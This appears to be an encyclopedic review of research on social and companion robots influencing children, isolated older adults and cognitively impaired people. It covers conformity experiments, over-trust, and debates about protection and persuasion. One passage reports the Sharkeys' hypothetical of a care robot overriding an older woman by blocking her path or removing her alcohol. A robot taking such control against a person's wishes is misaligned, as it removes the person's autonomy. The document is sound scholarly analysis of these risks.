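# Influence and Over-Trust Risks of Social and Companion Robots for Children, Isolated Older Adults and Cognitively Impaired Users

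## Social robots, conformity and over-trust

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) lists museum guides, therapeutic aids in care homes and teaching aids in primary schools among the current uses of social robots. A companion robot is a social robot that keeps a person company over weeks or years, and the term includes robotic pets and talking toys.

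Social robots differ in form and in whether they can speak. Nao is a humanoid a little under 60 centimetres tall that walks, gestures and talks. Furhat is a talking head with an animated face projected from inside onto a translucent mask. PARO is a robotic baby seal with sensors for touch, sound and nearby objects. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025) describe it among other companion robots in their review of research with older adults, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*. PARO makes seal noises and does not speak, so it may soothe people or win their affection but cannot give them a wrong answer. AI-powered plush toys can give children wrong answers, because they use a microphone and a speaker to pass a child's words to a language model and play back the reply it composes on the spot.

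Worries about influence centre on three groups of users who may be less able to check or refuse what a robot says. Children have less knowledge to check an answer against, and the adult who gives them the robot may lend it some authority. Isolated older adults may have nobody to ask for a second opinion, even if their thinking is unimpaired. People with cognitive impairment may forget the robot's earlier mistakes. This group includes people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact, and people with dementia, who have lost much of that independence.

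These are reasons to suspect a greater risk, but they do not establish one. Older adults are not credulous as a group. Gul and colleagues cite research in which older adults tended to talk about new technology with distrust.

### Asch's line experiment

Much of the research on robots and conformity borrows its design from an experiment on human groups, reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. All but one of the students were working for Asch. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of the others before he answered.

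On 12 of the 18 trials, the critical trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. They answered correctly on the six neutral trials, which kept suspicion down. The task was easy. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and people judging alone erred less than 1% of the time.

Conformity means changing one's answer or behaviour to match that of others. When the majority gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 subjects went along with it 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never conformed, and a few conformed nearly every time. Vollmer and colleagues give the overall conformity rate as 32%, a figure from Asch's first report in 1951.

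The result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with five confederates per group and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. These findings are easy to overstate. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists retell their classic studies, points out that roughly 68% of critical answers were independent, although accounts often lead with the 75% of subjects who conformed at least once.

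In Asch's conformity experiments, participants made errors 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, after which more opponents added little. Having one partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. A companion robot is normally a single opponent, so Asch's figures suggest it would put only weak pressure on someone's judgment of plain facts. But a person who lives alone with the robot also lacks a partner who could reduce that pressure.

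### Two reasons for going along

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Still others yielded so as "not to spoil your results", deferring more to the experimenter than to the group.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard named the two main motives for conformity. Normative influence leads people to go along with others to win their acceptance, even when the right answer is obvious. Informational influence leads them to go along because they take others' answers as evidence of what is true. The two usually occur together, but a person may express a view they don't believe, or believe an opponent they don't want to please.

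Private answers help separate the pressure to fit in from trust in the group's judgment, since nobody can disapprove of an answer they never hear. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which conformity fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private, compared with 1% errors in a control group under no pressure. By simple subtraction, about 30 percentage points came from having to answer in front of others and about 11 from taking the group's word as evidence. The second figure may be too low because, as Sowden and colleagues note, a subject who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and push back against the group.

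Deutsch and Gerard expected people who doubt their own judgment to be more open to both kinds of influence. In their face-to-face condition, students made an average of 3.00 conforming errors with the lines in view and 4.08 when they had to answer from memory. It is natural to expect a similar effect in people with failing memories, but this is a guess, because the condition included only 13 students, all healthy.

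A robot can exert normative influence only if the user cares, at some level, about its approval, whereas informational influence requires only that the user think the robot knows the right answer.

### Computers as social actors

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people care about a machine's approval, whether or not they think it sensible. Their hypothesis, usually called "computers as social actors", is that people apply the rules of human social life to machines automatically and without noticing. Their explanation is that the brain did not evolve a ready way to tell social machines from people, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. They said the effect held in every group they had tested, including technology experts.

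Their best-known evidence concerns people's tendency to soften a judgment when the person they are judging asks for it. In the original experiment, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated the tutor. The average rating was 5.6 among those who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among those who answered on an identical computer in another room.

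If the hypothesis holds, it should apply strongly to robots, which add a body, a voice and a gaze. According to Vollmer and colleagues, it implies that people of any age should yield involuntarily to social pressure from robots. But in their robot version of Asch's experiment, children conformed and adults did not, which counts against the prediction for all ages.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, failed to replicate the politeness experiment with 132 participants, where the original comparison had 20. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. She suggests that people respond politely to new technology and stop as they get used to it. She acknowledges other possible explanations, such as that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data over the internet and been polite to both. The experiment also tested desktop computers, not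 robots. Still, the claim that everyone responds this way to any machine, regardless of experience, looks wrong.

Weaker versions of the claim are easier to defend. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* ties the effect to cues that people recognise as social. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes an extension in which people develop separate habits for machines after dealing with them for long enough. If that is right, familiarity should protect adults to some degree, but it should protect three-year-olds less because they have little experience with machines.

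### Trust, compliance and over-trust

Conformity experiments record what people do, whereas much of the research on older adults measures how much they trust a robot.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and whether trust leads to it depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. Someone may trust a device but have no time to use it, or doubt it but use it anyway because their hands are full.

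By this definition, everyone who trusts is in one sense vulnerable, because trust matters only where something can go wrong. Vulnerable users differ from others in how much they depend on the robot and how little they can do to check it. Gul and colleagues describe a model that sorts the influences on trust into human factors (age, personality, expertise), robot factors (reliability, appearance) and contextual factors (the task, the setting, the other people involved). Memory loss is a human factor and living alone is a contextual one, so two people can be equally vulnerable for different reasons. Gul and colleagues also describe a distinction between performance-based trust, which rests on the robot's competence at a task, and relation-based trust, in which the user accepts the robot as a social partner. A companion robot could gain a lot of relation-based trust through months of pleasant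 company without giving its owner any evidence about whether it is right about medicines.

Compliance is doing what a robot asks or advises when one could refuse. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, measure it against the baseline rate at which people take the same action without the robot's cue. If 70 people in 100 drink a glass of water when a robot suggests it and 60 would have done so anyway, the robot accounts for ten. Social psychologists, including Sowden and colleagues, also use "compliance" to mean public agreement without private belief. Robot researchers usually use the word without implying anything about what the person thinks.

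Over-trust is relying on a robot more than its reliability in the task warrants. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's reliability. Lee and See instead treat over-trust as an attitude, in which trust exceeds what the system can do. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, found little research on excessive trust in robots and no shared framework for it.

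Trust and compliance differ, so a questionnaire and observed behavior can give different results without either being wrong. People follow robots for reasons other than trust. Gul and colleagues mention an experiment whose participants obeyed a robot partly out of enthusiasm for taking part in science and partly because they saw it as an extension of the researchers. Some of Asch's subjects gave him similar reasons. Such motives are a persistent problem for laboratory studies, including those in which people follow a robot during a staged evacuation.

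Self-reports may understate a robot's influence. All of Asch's yielding subjects underestimated how often they had conformed, and Reeves and Nass thought surveys alone could not test their hypothesis, because people do not notice their own social responses to machines. A person could therefore report not trusting a robot and still follow its suggestions.

Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of older adults' trust in robots, published between 2013 and 2024. Most took place in laboratories and relied on self-report, and many recruited healthy participants without age-related disabilities. Several questionnaires measured acceptance of the robot as a proxy for trust. One widely used questionnaire includes the item "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice", which measures people's predictions about themselves. These answers are weak evidence of what an isolated or confused person would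 do with bad advice.

### A robot that is right 90% of the time

Even a perfect measure of reliance would leave open how much reliance is too much. Suppose a robot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. One user, deciding alone, is right 95% of the time and another 60%. Suppose also that the robot's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Over 100 questions, always following the robot works out like this:

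| | User right 95% of the time | User right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when deciding alone | 5 | 40 |
| Own errors that the robot corrects | 4.5 | 36 |
| Own right answers given up | 9.5 | 6 |
| Errors when always following | 10 | 10 |

The stronger user doubles her errors by following the robot. When they disagree, the robot is right only about a third of the time (4.5 cases in 14), so she should usually keep her own answer. Following it cuts the weaker user's errors by three quarters. The robot is right in 86% of his disagreements with it (36 cases in 42), so it is reasonable for him to rely on it heavily.

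Always following the robot is also dangerous, because he accepts all ten of its errors unchecked. Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, and they may not be. His 40 mistakes might be small ones about television schedules, while the robot's ten include a wrong dose of medicine. If the robot's average error is more than four times as harmful as his, following it leaves him worse off, even though it is right far more often.

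A robot that is right 90% of the time overall can also be much less reliable on some subjects. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's different functions. Suppose the robot is right on all of 80 questions about the weather and on half of 20 questions about medicines, which averages 90%. The weaker user, if he is right 60% of the time on medicines too, would do better answering those questions alone. He would do better still to follow the robot on the weather and ask a pharmacist about medicines, provided he can tell that the robot is less reliable on medicines.

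## Three views of robot influence on vulnerable people

Researchers disagree about how well vulnerable users can tell when a robot is wrong, and about what to do if they can't. The protective view is that these users are unusually open to a robot's influence, that errors and commercial motives will affect them through the robot, and that safeguards should come first. The selective-user view is that children and older adults judge robots mainly by performance, that the influence measured in laboratory studies is small or depends on the setting, and that people also lose out when they distrust or abandon a useful robot. The beneficial-influence view is that many care robots are meant to persuade people to exercise, take medicine or practise a skill, so society should govern that influence rather than try to remove it.

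Few writers hold only one of these views. Vollmer and colleagues, who found that children conformed to robots and adults did not, offer arguments for all three.

### The protective view

Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield have argued for protection. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) begin by arguing that a childcare robot will sell only if it lets parents stay away for longer than a video does. A video occupies a small child for a while, but she gets fidgety and a parent has to keep looking in. The robot therefore has to keep the child safe and entertained and, ideally, form a bond with her. Marketing for a talking Hello Kitty robot already recommended it to people without much time for their children.

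Children bond with robots readily and can stay attached even after seeing a robot's limits. Turkle and colleagues, whose work Sharkey and Sharkey cite, introduced 60 children aged five to thirteen to two robots at MIT, Cog and Kismet. When Kismet failed to speak, children decided it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. They still saw the robots as possible friends after the researchers showed them how the machines worked. A child who explains away a failure does not learn how often the robot fails. Some designs also make failures harder to spot. PaPeRo, a childcare robot from the Japanese company NEC, joked or danced when it had difficulty with a conversation.

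Infants also look to a carer's face to find out what is safe. In an experiment by Sorce and colleagues, one-year-olds crawled over an apparent drop, covered with clear plastic, if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. Sharkey and Sharkey reasoned that a robot could easily make approving faces, but that it would have to recognise what a child was about to do and judge whether that was sensible for her in order to approve of the right things. They thought this unlikely. They expected robots to hold "superficially convincing" conversations with young children within five to ten years, and toys that run on language models now have such conversations.

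But their gravest warning is about the emotional damage that near-exclusive robot care might do to children under five. They infer it from research on human neglect and attachment, and acknowledge that no direct evidence exists, because the experiment would be unethical. They have no objection to robots as toys, teaching aids or therapeutic tools, and think occasional care by a robot may be no worse than a few hours of television. Their argument about emotional damage therefore has little bearing on a toy that a child plays with for half an hour, but their argument about misplaced belief still applies, because they also count it as harmful deceit when a robot's lifelike behaviour leads parents to overestimate its abilities. They want codes of practice, and perhaps laws, to keep advertising realistic and to require warnings about overuse. Vollmer and colleagues also worry that people may comply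 more with a robot's product recommendations than with ordinary advertising.

*Granny and the robots* (2012), the Sharkeys' paper on eldercare, raises six concerns: less human contact, feeling like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and uncertainty about how much control a confused person should have over a robot. A lifelike robot can make people think it has more social understanding than it does. Relatives may make this mistake too, and visit less: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". The paper treats the very old and infirm, like children, as needing special protection, and notes that neglect laws might give children some protection but that older people have no equivalent. It suggests limiting how long a person may be alone with a robot and requiring robots to ask before moving anyone. It rejects both a blanket ban and the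 charge that robot companions are unethical simply because they deceive.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, describe how a robot's advice could turn into control. A robot that watches for danger might start by warning an older woman away from the basement stairs. Commercial pressure to let carers stay away longer would then encourage designers to let the robot act alone. It might block her path, or take away a bottle of alcohol in case she got drunk and fell. They argue that robots can follow well-specified rules but are poor at working out what people intend. A human carer, by contrast, can guess that a child piling up blocks is trying to reach a window handle.

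Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, apply the protective argument to children's healthcare. In their definition, a person over-trusts a robot when she accepts a risk because she believes the robot can do something it can't or because she expects it to reduce the danger. For example, a parent might let her son climb stairs in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports his limbs, because she wrongly thinks it can manage stairs or because she expects it to catch him if he slips.

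They give several reasons to expect over-trust in children. Young children have little experience of robots, much of it from television and the internet, and have trouble reasoning about the hazards of complex devices. Teenagers tend to seek risks. Parents may be too busy to study a device's limits, or too invested in it as a possible cure. A parent might let a robotic therapy coach carry on despite her child's distress, thinking it knows better than she does when to stop. A doctor could likewise let an exoskeleton finish its set 20 repetitions after the patient starts to complain. If this is right, adult supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the supervisor may over-trust the robot too.

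Making the robot more reliable does not solve the problem either, because people tend to discount the possibility that a usually reliable machine will fail. Borenstein and colleagues therefore consider warnings, robots that work only when a carer is nearby, and even robots that fail on purpose to keep users alert. They recognise that deliberate failure can be dangerous. An exoskeleton that stops before a child climbs a ladder may prevent a fall, but one that stops halfway up would almost guarantee an injury.

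Most of their evidence comes from adults, including airline crews, drivers who followed satellite navigation into lakes, and people in a staged evacuation, so applying it to children is an inference. They also surveyed parents of children with movement disabilities, and more than 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations in an exoskeleton (*Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, 2018). *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2019) concludes that over-trust "appears to be likely". But the 62% figure is self-reported, and it measures parents' trust in their child at least as much as their trust in the device. An exoskeleton also doesn't talk or keep anyone company, so the result applies to social robots only by analogy.

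Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) are stricter than the Sharkeys. In *In The Hands Of Machines*, they call it unethical, and not just misguided, to substitute robots for genuine social interaction. They expect economic pressure on aged care to reduce human contact even if robots take over only service tasks. Torras (2010), in *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, agrees with the Sharkeys that ethical scrutiny should come before robots are mass-marketed, and wants the debate to reach the general public. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) reply to such commentaries in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, where they place themselves in "the middle ground".

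### The selective-user view

The case for the selective user draws on several writers, not all of whom share its conclusions. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agrees with the Sharkeys on many important points but thinks robots are unlikely to do children significant psychological harm. She warns that exaggerating a threat is as unhelpful as trivialising it.

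For older adults, the central claim is that trust in a robot depends more on its performance than on its charm. Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, describe an experiment in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly, but trusted it significantly less after it made a medication error, however warm it was. They conclude that trust in sensitive tasks depends mainly on reliability. If this holds generally, a companion robot cannot gain lasting trust about medicines just by being pleasant.

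Masala and Giorgi also report that when a robot recommended supplements, older adults went on to trust its recommendations of medicines for more severe conditions. This finding fits the view less well. Good advice about supplements is weak evidence of competence with medicines, so a carefully selective user would have been warier.

The equivalent claim for children is that they show selective trust, a preference for informants who have been accurate before. If so, they should lose confidence in a toy that keeps getting things wrong. But they may keep trusting it if they decide the robot is shy or asleep, as children who met Kismet did when it failed to respond.

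Another argument is that people obey robots in laboratories to please the researcher and would not obey them at home. Vollmer and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their own results, that the children may have conformed because an adult experimenter had given the robots authority. They reply that robots outside the laboratory also usually belong to a person or organisation, and may carry that owner's influence. This is a good reply, because a toy from a parent or a robot in a hospital ward also comes with an adult's apparent endorsement. The laboratory may therefore exaggerate the effect rather than create it.

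Distrust is also a risk. Gul and colleagues cite research in which patients with more trust in their healthcare providers were more likely to attend a follow-up visit, take their medicines and stay in care. Those providers were human, but if the pattern also holds for robots, an older person who ignores a reliable reminder robot will miss doses. Gul and colleagues suggest that some older adults distrust robots because they first overestimate what robots can do. If so, honest marketing would reduce both over-trust and the disappointment that follows.

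Many users may lose interest in their robots. *Granny and the robots* recounts a 2007 Reuters report about ifbot, a talking robot for older people. The director of a Japanese care home said that residents had liked it for about a month, after which it spent most of two years in a corner. "Stuffed animals are more popular," the director said. An unused robot cannot mislead people or remind them to take their pills. The anecdote is weaker evidence today because ifbot relied on stored interaction patterns, and a robot that composes new replies may stay interesting for longer.

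### The beneficial-influence view

Vollmer and colleagues point out that conforming to a robot can be good for people, for instance in healthcare or education. They call for discussion of whether regulation should protect children and how to design it without holding back a promising field.

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at a nursing home what they would want from a robot whose job included persuasion. The planned robot would find residents, remind them of therapy sessions, walk them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. The 23 participants were eight carers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they discussed each of the robot's tasks and chose the three most important values for that task from 14 cards. The researchers also held two group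 discussions, and in one they demonstrated possible interactions with a real robot and asked residents for their reactions.

One therapist said, "Trust is the prerequisite to work with [the robot]." A carer thought that residents would have to trust the robot before they followed it, and a resident wanted to be able to trust its decisions. These participants thought the robot could not do its job unless older people were ready to follow it, whereas the protective view treats that readiness as a source of danger.

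Participants also wanted the robot to try a little to persuade residents. A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice to motivate a resident, and doubted that a robot could sense when two more sentences might help and when there was no chance. Two relatives wanted the robot to have some authority, as long as it was polite. Everyone agreed, however, that a resident could ultimately refuse. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Staff wanted the robot to tell them about refusals so that they could step in. They were less willing to defer to residents on safety. One carer said that some residents should not walk back to their rooms alone, even if they wanted to, because they cannot judge the danger.

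Every group except the residents insisted that the robot try to motivate residents before accepting a refusal. Most of the support for persuasion therefore came from people the robot would not be persuading. The interviews also included only five residents, who were discussing a robot that was not yet in service. The interviews are good evidence of what people in a nursing home value, but they can't show how residents would respond to a persistent or mistaken robot.

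Hospital staff describe children's trust in similar terms. In UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children's outlook*, specialists who oversaw visits by a companion robot called Robin counted a "new, trusting friendship" among the benefits. Parents reported a 75% fall in their children's negative feelings after a visit from Robin and no change after a visit by tablet, but positive feelings rose by 16% with the tablet and not at all with Robin. In *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting* (2025), healthcare staff thought robots could help build rapport and involve patients in their own care. They also wanted developers to consult them throughout, partly to minimise harm.

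*Granny and the robots* contains a good example of governed influence, although it involves no robot. Orpwood and colleagues fitted out a home for a man with dementia after recording his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. If he went near the apartment door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted care staff. His sleep and continence improved. A daughter's voice is a powerful influence, and a company could misuse it to sell him things. Here, people who knew him chose how to use it, the door stayed unlocked and staff followed up. One man's customised home is weak evidence about mass-produced robots, but it shows that strong influence can leave a person free to ignore it.

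### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a given benefit justifies, but much of it depends on facts that experiments and field studies can test.

The Sharkeys group the very young with the very old, but the two may be vulnerable in different ways or to different degrees. Vollmer and colleagues tested children aged seven to nine and adults aged 18 to 69, so their results don't show when conformity to robots fades in adolescence or whether it returns in late old age.

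The views also differ on how users will respond to a robot's mistakes. If users are selective, mistakes should make them rely on the robot less, ideally only for the kind of task it got wrong. If the protective view is right, many vulnerable users will excuse or overlook the mistakes. Users can react only to errors they detect, so their ability to check the robot's advice matters a great deal. An older woman may be as critical as anyone and still follow bad advice about her pills because she can't read the label and has nobody to ask.

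Stress could change how even usually careful people behave. Borenstein and colleagues note that people who had seen a robot make a mistake mostly ignored it in computer-simulated emergencies, but followed one in a staged evacuation of a real building. It matters whether fear, time pressure or the robot's physical presence explains the difference, and whether children and frail adults behave the same way.

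Studies of longer use could support either side, because months with a robot might deepen a user's trust or give the user time to notice its mistakes and get bored. A single laboratory session cannot show which happens.

Finally, the beneficial-influence view depends on whether design can correct people's trust in robots. If warnings or admissions of uncertainty work, robots can persuade people without misleading them. If children ignore such signals, as they ignored the explanations of Cog and Kismet, protecting them will have to depend more on supervision and product rules. Design can also restore trust that a robot has not earned. Borenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot's apologies and promises, shown only as messages on a computer screen, persuaded people to trust it again after it had made mistakes.

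## Whether children conform to robots when adults do not

The claim that children conform to robots but adults don't comes mainly from two experiments that Vollmer and colleagues ran in Plymouth. They used Asch's line-matching task, with three Nao robots in place of his student actors.

Sixty adults did the task in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to judge the lines alone, 20 with three human confederates and 20 with three robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, did it in a spare classroom at their primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. Everyone judged 18 sets of lines on a television screen and answered aloud, after any confederates or robots had spoken. As in Asch's experiment, the confederates and robots gave wrong answers on 12 critical trials and right answers on six neutral ones.

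The researchers tried to make the robots seem like individuals by naming them Snap, Crackle and Pop and giving each its own voice and eye colour. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots while explaining the task, as if instructing them too. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half to add social pressure.

The table shows how often people chose the right line. Its counts are back-calculated from the paper's published statistics and reproduce them. The University of Plymouth also reports that the children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots.

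| Correct answers | Alone | With three robots | With three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, critical trials | 99% (238 of 240) | 97.5% (234 of 240) | 85% (205 of 240) |
| Adults, neutral trials | about 96% | about 94% | about 92.5% |
| Children, critical trials | 87% (218 of 252) | 75% (199 of 264) | not tested |
| Children, neutral trials | about 74% | about 81% | not tested |

On critical trials, human confederates lowered the adults' accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Robots lowered it by less than two points, but they lowered the children's accuracy by 11.

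The children who sat with the robots made 65 errors on critical trials, and 48 of those errors (74%) matched the robots' answer. Each set had two wrong lines, so random errors would have matched about half the time. Digital Trends misreported this share of errors as the share of children who gave the same wrong answer as the robots. The children repeated the robots' wrong answer on 18% of critical trials and chose the right line on three quarters of them.

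Some of those errors would have happened anyway. Children working alone got 13% of critical trials wrong, and at that rate they would have made about 36 errors in the 264 answers they gave with the robots. The robots therefore account for about 29 extra errors, a little over one per child. If the 36 expected errors were split evenly between the two wrong lines, about 18 would not have matched the robots' answer. The actual number was 17, so nearly all the extra errors were copies of the robots' answer.

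### Why distraction is an unlikely explanation

The children's accuracy fell only when the robots were wrong, which suggests that they were not simply distracted by the novelty of three talking robots in a classroom. Distraction should have lowered accuracy on neutral trials too, when the robots gave the right answer. On those trials the children were slightly more accurate than children working alone, though that difference could easily be chance. Distraction would also produce other wrong answers, not just copies of the robots' answer.

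It is still possible that distracted children stopped looking carefully at the lines and repeated what they had just heard. The robots would then have influenced them through inattention rather than a wish to fit in.

The right answer was less plain to children than to adults. Working alone, adults made two errors in 240 critical trials, while children got 13% of critical trials and about a quarter of neutral trials wrong. A child who isn't sure which line matches has a sensible reason to listen to three other answers. Some of the children's conformity may therefore have been informational, although Vollmer and colleagues treat the task as a test of normative influence on the grounds that the right answer is plain. The experiment had no private-answer condition that could separate the two kinds of influence.

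### Comparing the children with the adults

The paper reports its effects as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It gives −1.64 for adults with human confederates and −0.37 for children with robots, but these figures appear to have different baselines. They are consistent with a method that compares each condition with the average of all conditions in its experiment, and the adult experiment had three conditions while the children's had two. The figures therefore don't show that the adults' response to people was more than four times as strong as the children's response to robots.

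Compared with people working alone, the log-odds differ by about −3.0 for adults with people, −0.7 for children with robots and −1.1 for adults with robots. On this scale, robots seem to affect adults more than children, but only because the adults' errors rose from two to six. Percentage points are more reliable when errors are this rare.

The same method weakens the paper's test of whether robots influenced adults. That test found no significant effect (P = .48), but it seems to have compared the robot group with an average that included people who sat with human confederates. A more useful comparison, with adults working alone, shows four extra errors in 240 answers, a small difference that could well be chance.

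The paper analyses the two age groups separately and doesn't test whether robots affected them differently. By a rough calculation, the children's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points more than the adults', give or take 7. That supports the headline claim, but the calculation and, apparently, the paper's own analysis treat every answer as independent. Each child gave 12 critical answers, and a suggestible child might conform on many of them. If answers from the same child had a correlation of about 0.15, the children's result would no longer be statistically significant by the usual threshold. The researchers published every participant's answers, so anyone can check this.

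The experiment also can't show whether robots influence children more or less than other children do, because it had no condition with child confederates. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it is hard to get a group of children to act convincingly. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 42% of six- to eight-year-olds conformed to three classmates on Asch's task. But that is the percentage of children who conformed, while Vollmer's figures are based on individual answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether classmates or robots influence children more.

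The adults' resistance may also have been specific to these robots. The researchers had to seat the Naos on plastic boxes to bring their faces closer to the adults' eye level. Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* quotes Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, calling them "too small, too toylike" to influence adults. Adults said afterwards that they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to get the answer right. If that is why they resisted, they might still conform to a robot that seemed competent.

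Vollmer told Bower of *Science News* that children may see a robot as a social character instead of a machine. The children met the same robots at school, where an adult introduced the task as an "eye test" and treated the robots as fellow participants. The adults read an information sheet explaining that the research compared humans and robots. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the setting and the instructions rather than age.

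### When adults follow robots

Other experiments also found that adults do not conform to robots. Vollmer and colleagues describe one by Brandstetter and colleagues (2014), which used four Nao robots with individual outfits and recorded human voices. The researchers projected lines up to 110 centimetres long and ran 33 trials, some with an obvious answer and some without. Adults went along with human peers but not with robots, even when the answer was ambiguous. The same group later asked people to form English past tenses and again found that they conformed to humans but not to robots.

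*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) cites four studies in which adults resisted robots, including Vollmer's, and two in which they did not. Salomons and colleagues (2018) found that adults conformed significantly to robots' opinions in a task with deliberately ambiguous information. Their experiment could not show whether people conformed to fit in or because they thought the robots might be right. In a 2021 follow-up, they reported both kinds of influence, and the second, called informational influence, grew when people had more information about the robots' answers.

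Hertz and Wiese (2018) found that people yielded to normative influence more with humans than with machines, but that informational influence was about as strong from computers and robots as from humans. This difference would explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Adults who can see the right answer have little reason to seek a robot's approval, but those who are unsure may treat the robot as another source of evidence.

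Two results fit this pattern less well. Brandstetter's participants resisted even when the lines were ambiguous, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to make adults follow a robot. They may also need some reason to think it knows the answer. *Adults still can't resist* (Qin and colleagues, 2021) reported that a social robot could produce normative conformity in adults, so we can't conclude that adults never care what a robot thinks of them.

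Robots can also influence adults without giving them an answer. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had undergraduates play a computer game in which each key press inflates a balloon. A bigger balloon is worth more, but it can burst at any time and lose its value. The students played alone, beside a silent robot or beside a robot that urged them to take risks. Those the robot encouraged took more risks than the other groups, so its presence alone does not explain the effect.

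Players working alone became more careful after a balloon burst. According to the University of Southampton (2020), players with the encouraging robot kept taking as much risk as before. Hanoch thought the encouragement seemed to override their own experience. This matters for safety because a burst balloon is feedback that the last choice went wrong, and the encouraged players made less use of it. But the stakes were low, and some players may have taken the encouragement as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

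The experiment differs from Vollmer's in too many ways to show why one robot influenced adults and another did not. The encouraging robot was a Pepper, which is 1.21 metres tall according to SciTechDaily's *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), about twice the height of a Nao. It encouraged participants directly, while Snap, Crackle and Pop only stated their answers. The balloon game also has no visibly correct choice.

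### Teenagers and a wrong geometry solution

Teenagers fall between Vollmer's two age groups, and González-Oliveras and colleagues tested them on schoolwork rather than line judgments. Twenty-two students from one technical class in Sweden, with an average age of 16.5, each solved a geometry problem with a Furhat robot. An operator chose the robot's replies from a prepared script. The student and the robot first worked through two parts of the problem together, so the student had already had some useful help from the robot.

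The last part asked for an angle, Y, in terms of another angle, a. The correct answer was twice a, by a theorem the class had recently studied. When a student gave that answer, the robot disagreed and proposed four times a. The diagram contained another angle, b, equal to a, and the robot could argue that Y was twice the sum of a and b. Students who kept their answer heard up to six arguments. The robot finally asked each student to choose between the two solutions.

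Fourteen of the 22 students accepted the wrong solution, and the other eight kept the right answer. Three of the 14 agreed as soon as the robot disagreed with them, and 11 gave way during the debate. The researchers counted students as persuaded only if they agreed both at the final question and earlier, since those who gave in only at the end might have done so to end the conversation.

The students knew enough to answer correctly. Before the robot made its claim, 21 of the 22 had named the right theorem, stated the right relationship or used it in a calculation, and the other did so during the debate. Yet the robot persuaded 11 of them, and eight of those had shown some agreement by its second scored challenge.

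Although 64% of the students gave way, there were only 22 of them, so the true rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The sample was also narrow, with 19 boys and three girls, all volunteers in the last week of term.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no control group. Some students might have changed their answer if they had heard the same arguments from a classmate, read them on paper or just been asked whether they were sure. The 14 students show that people can give up a correct answer while arguing with a robot, but not how much the robot itself contributed.

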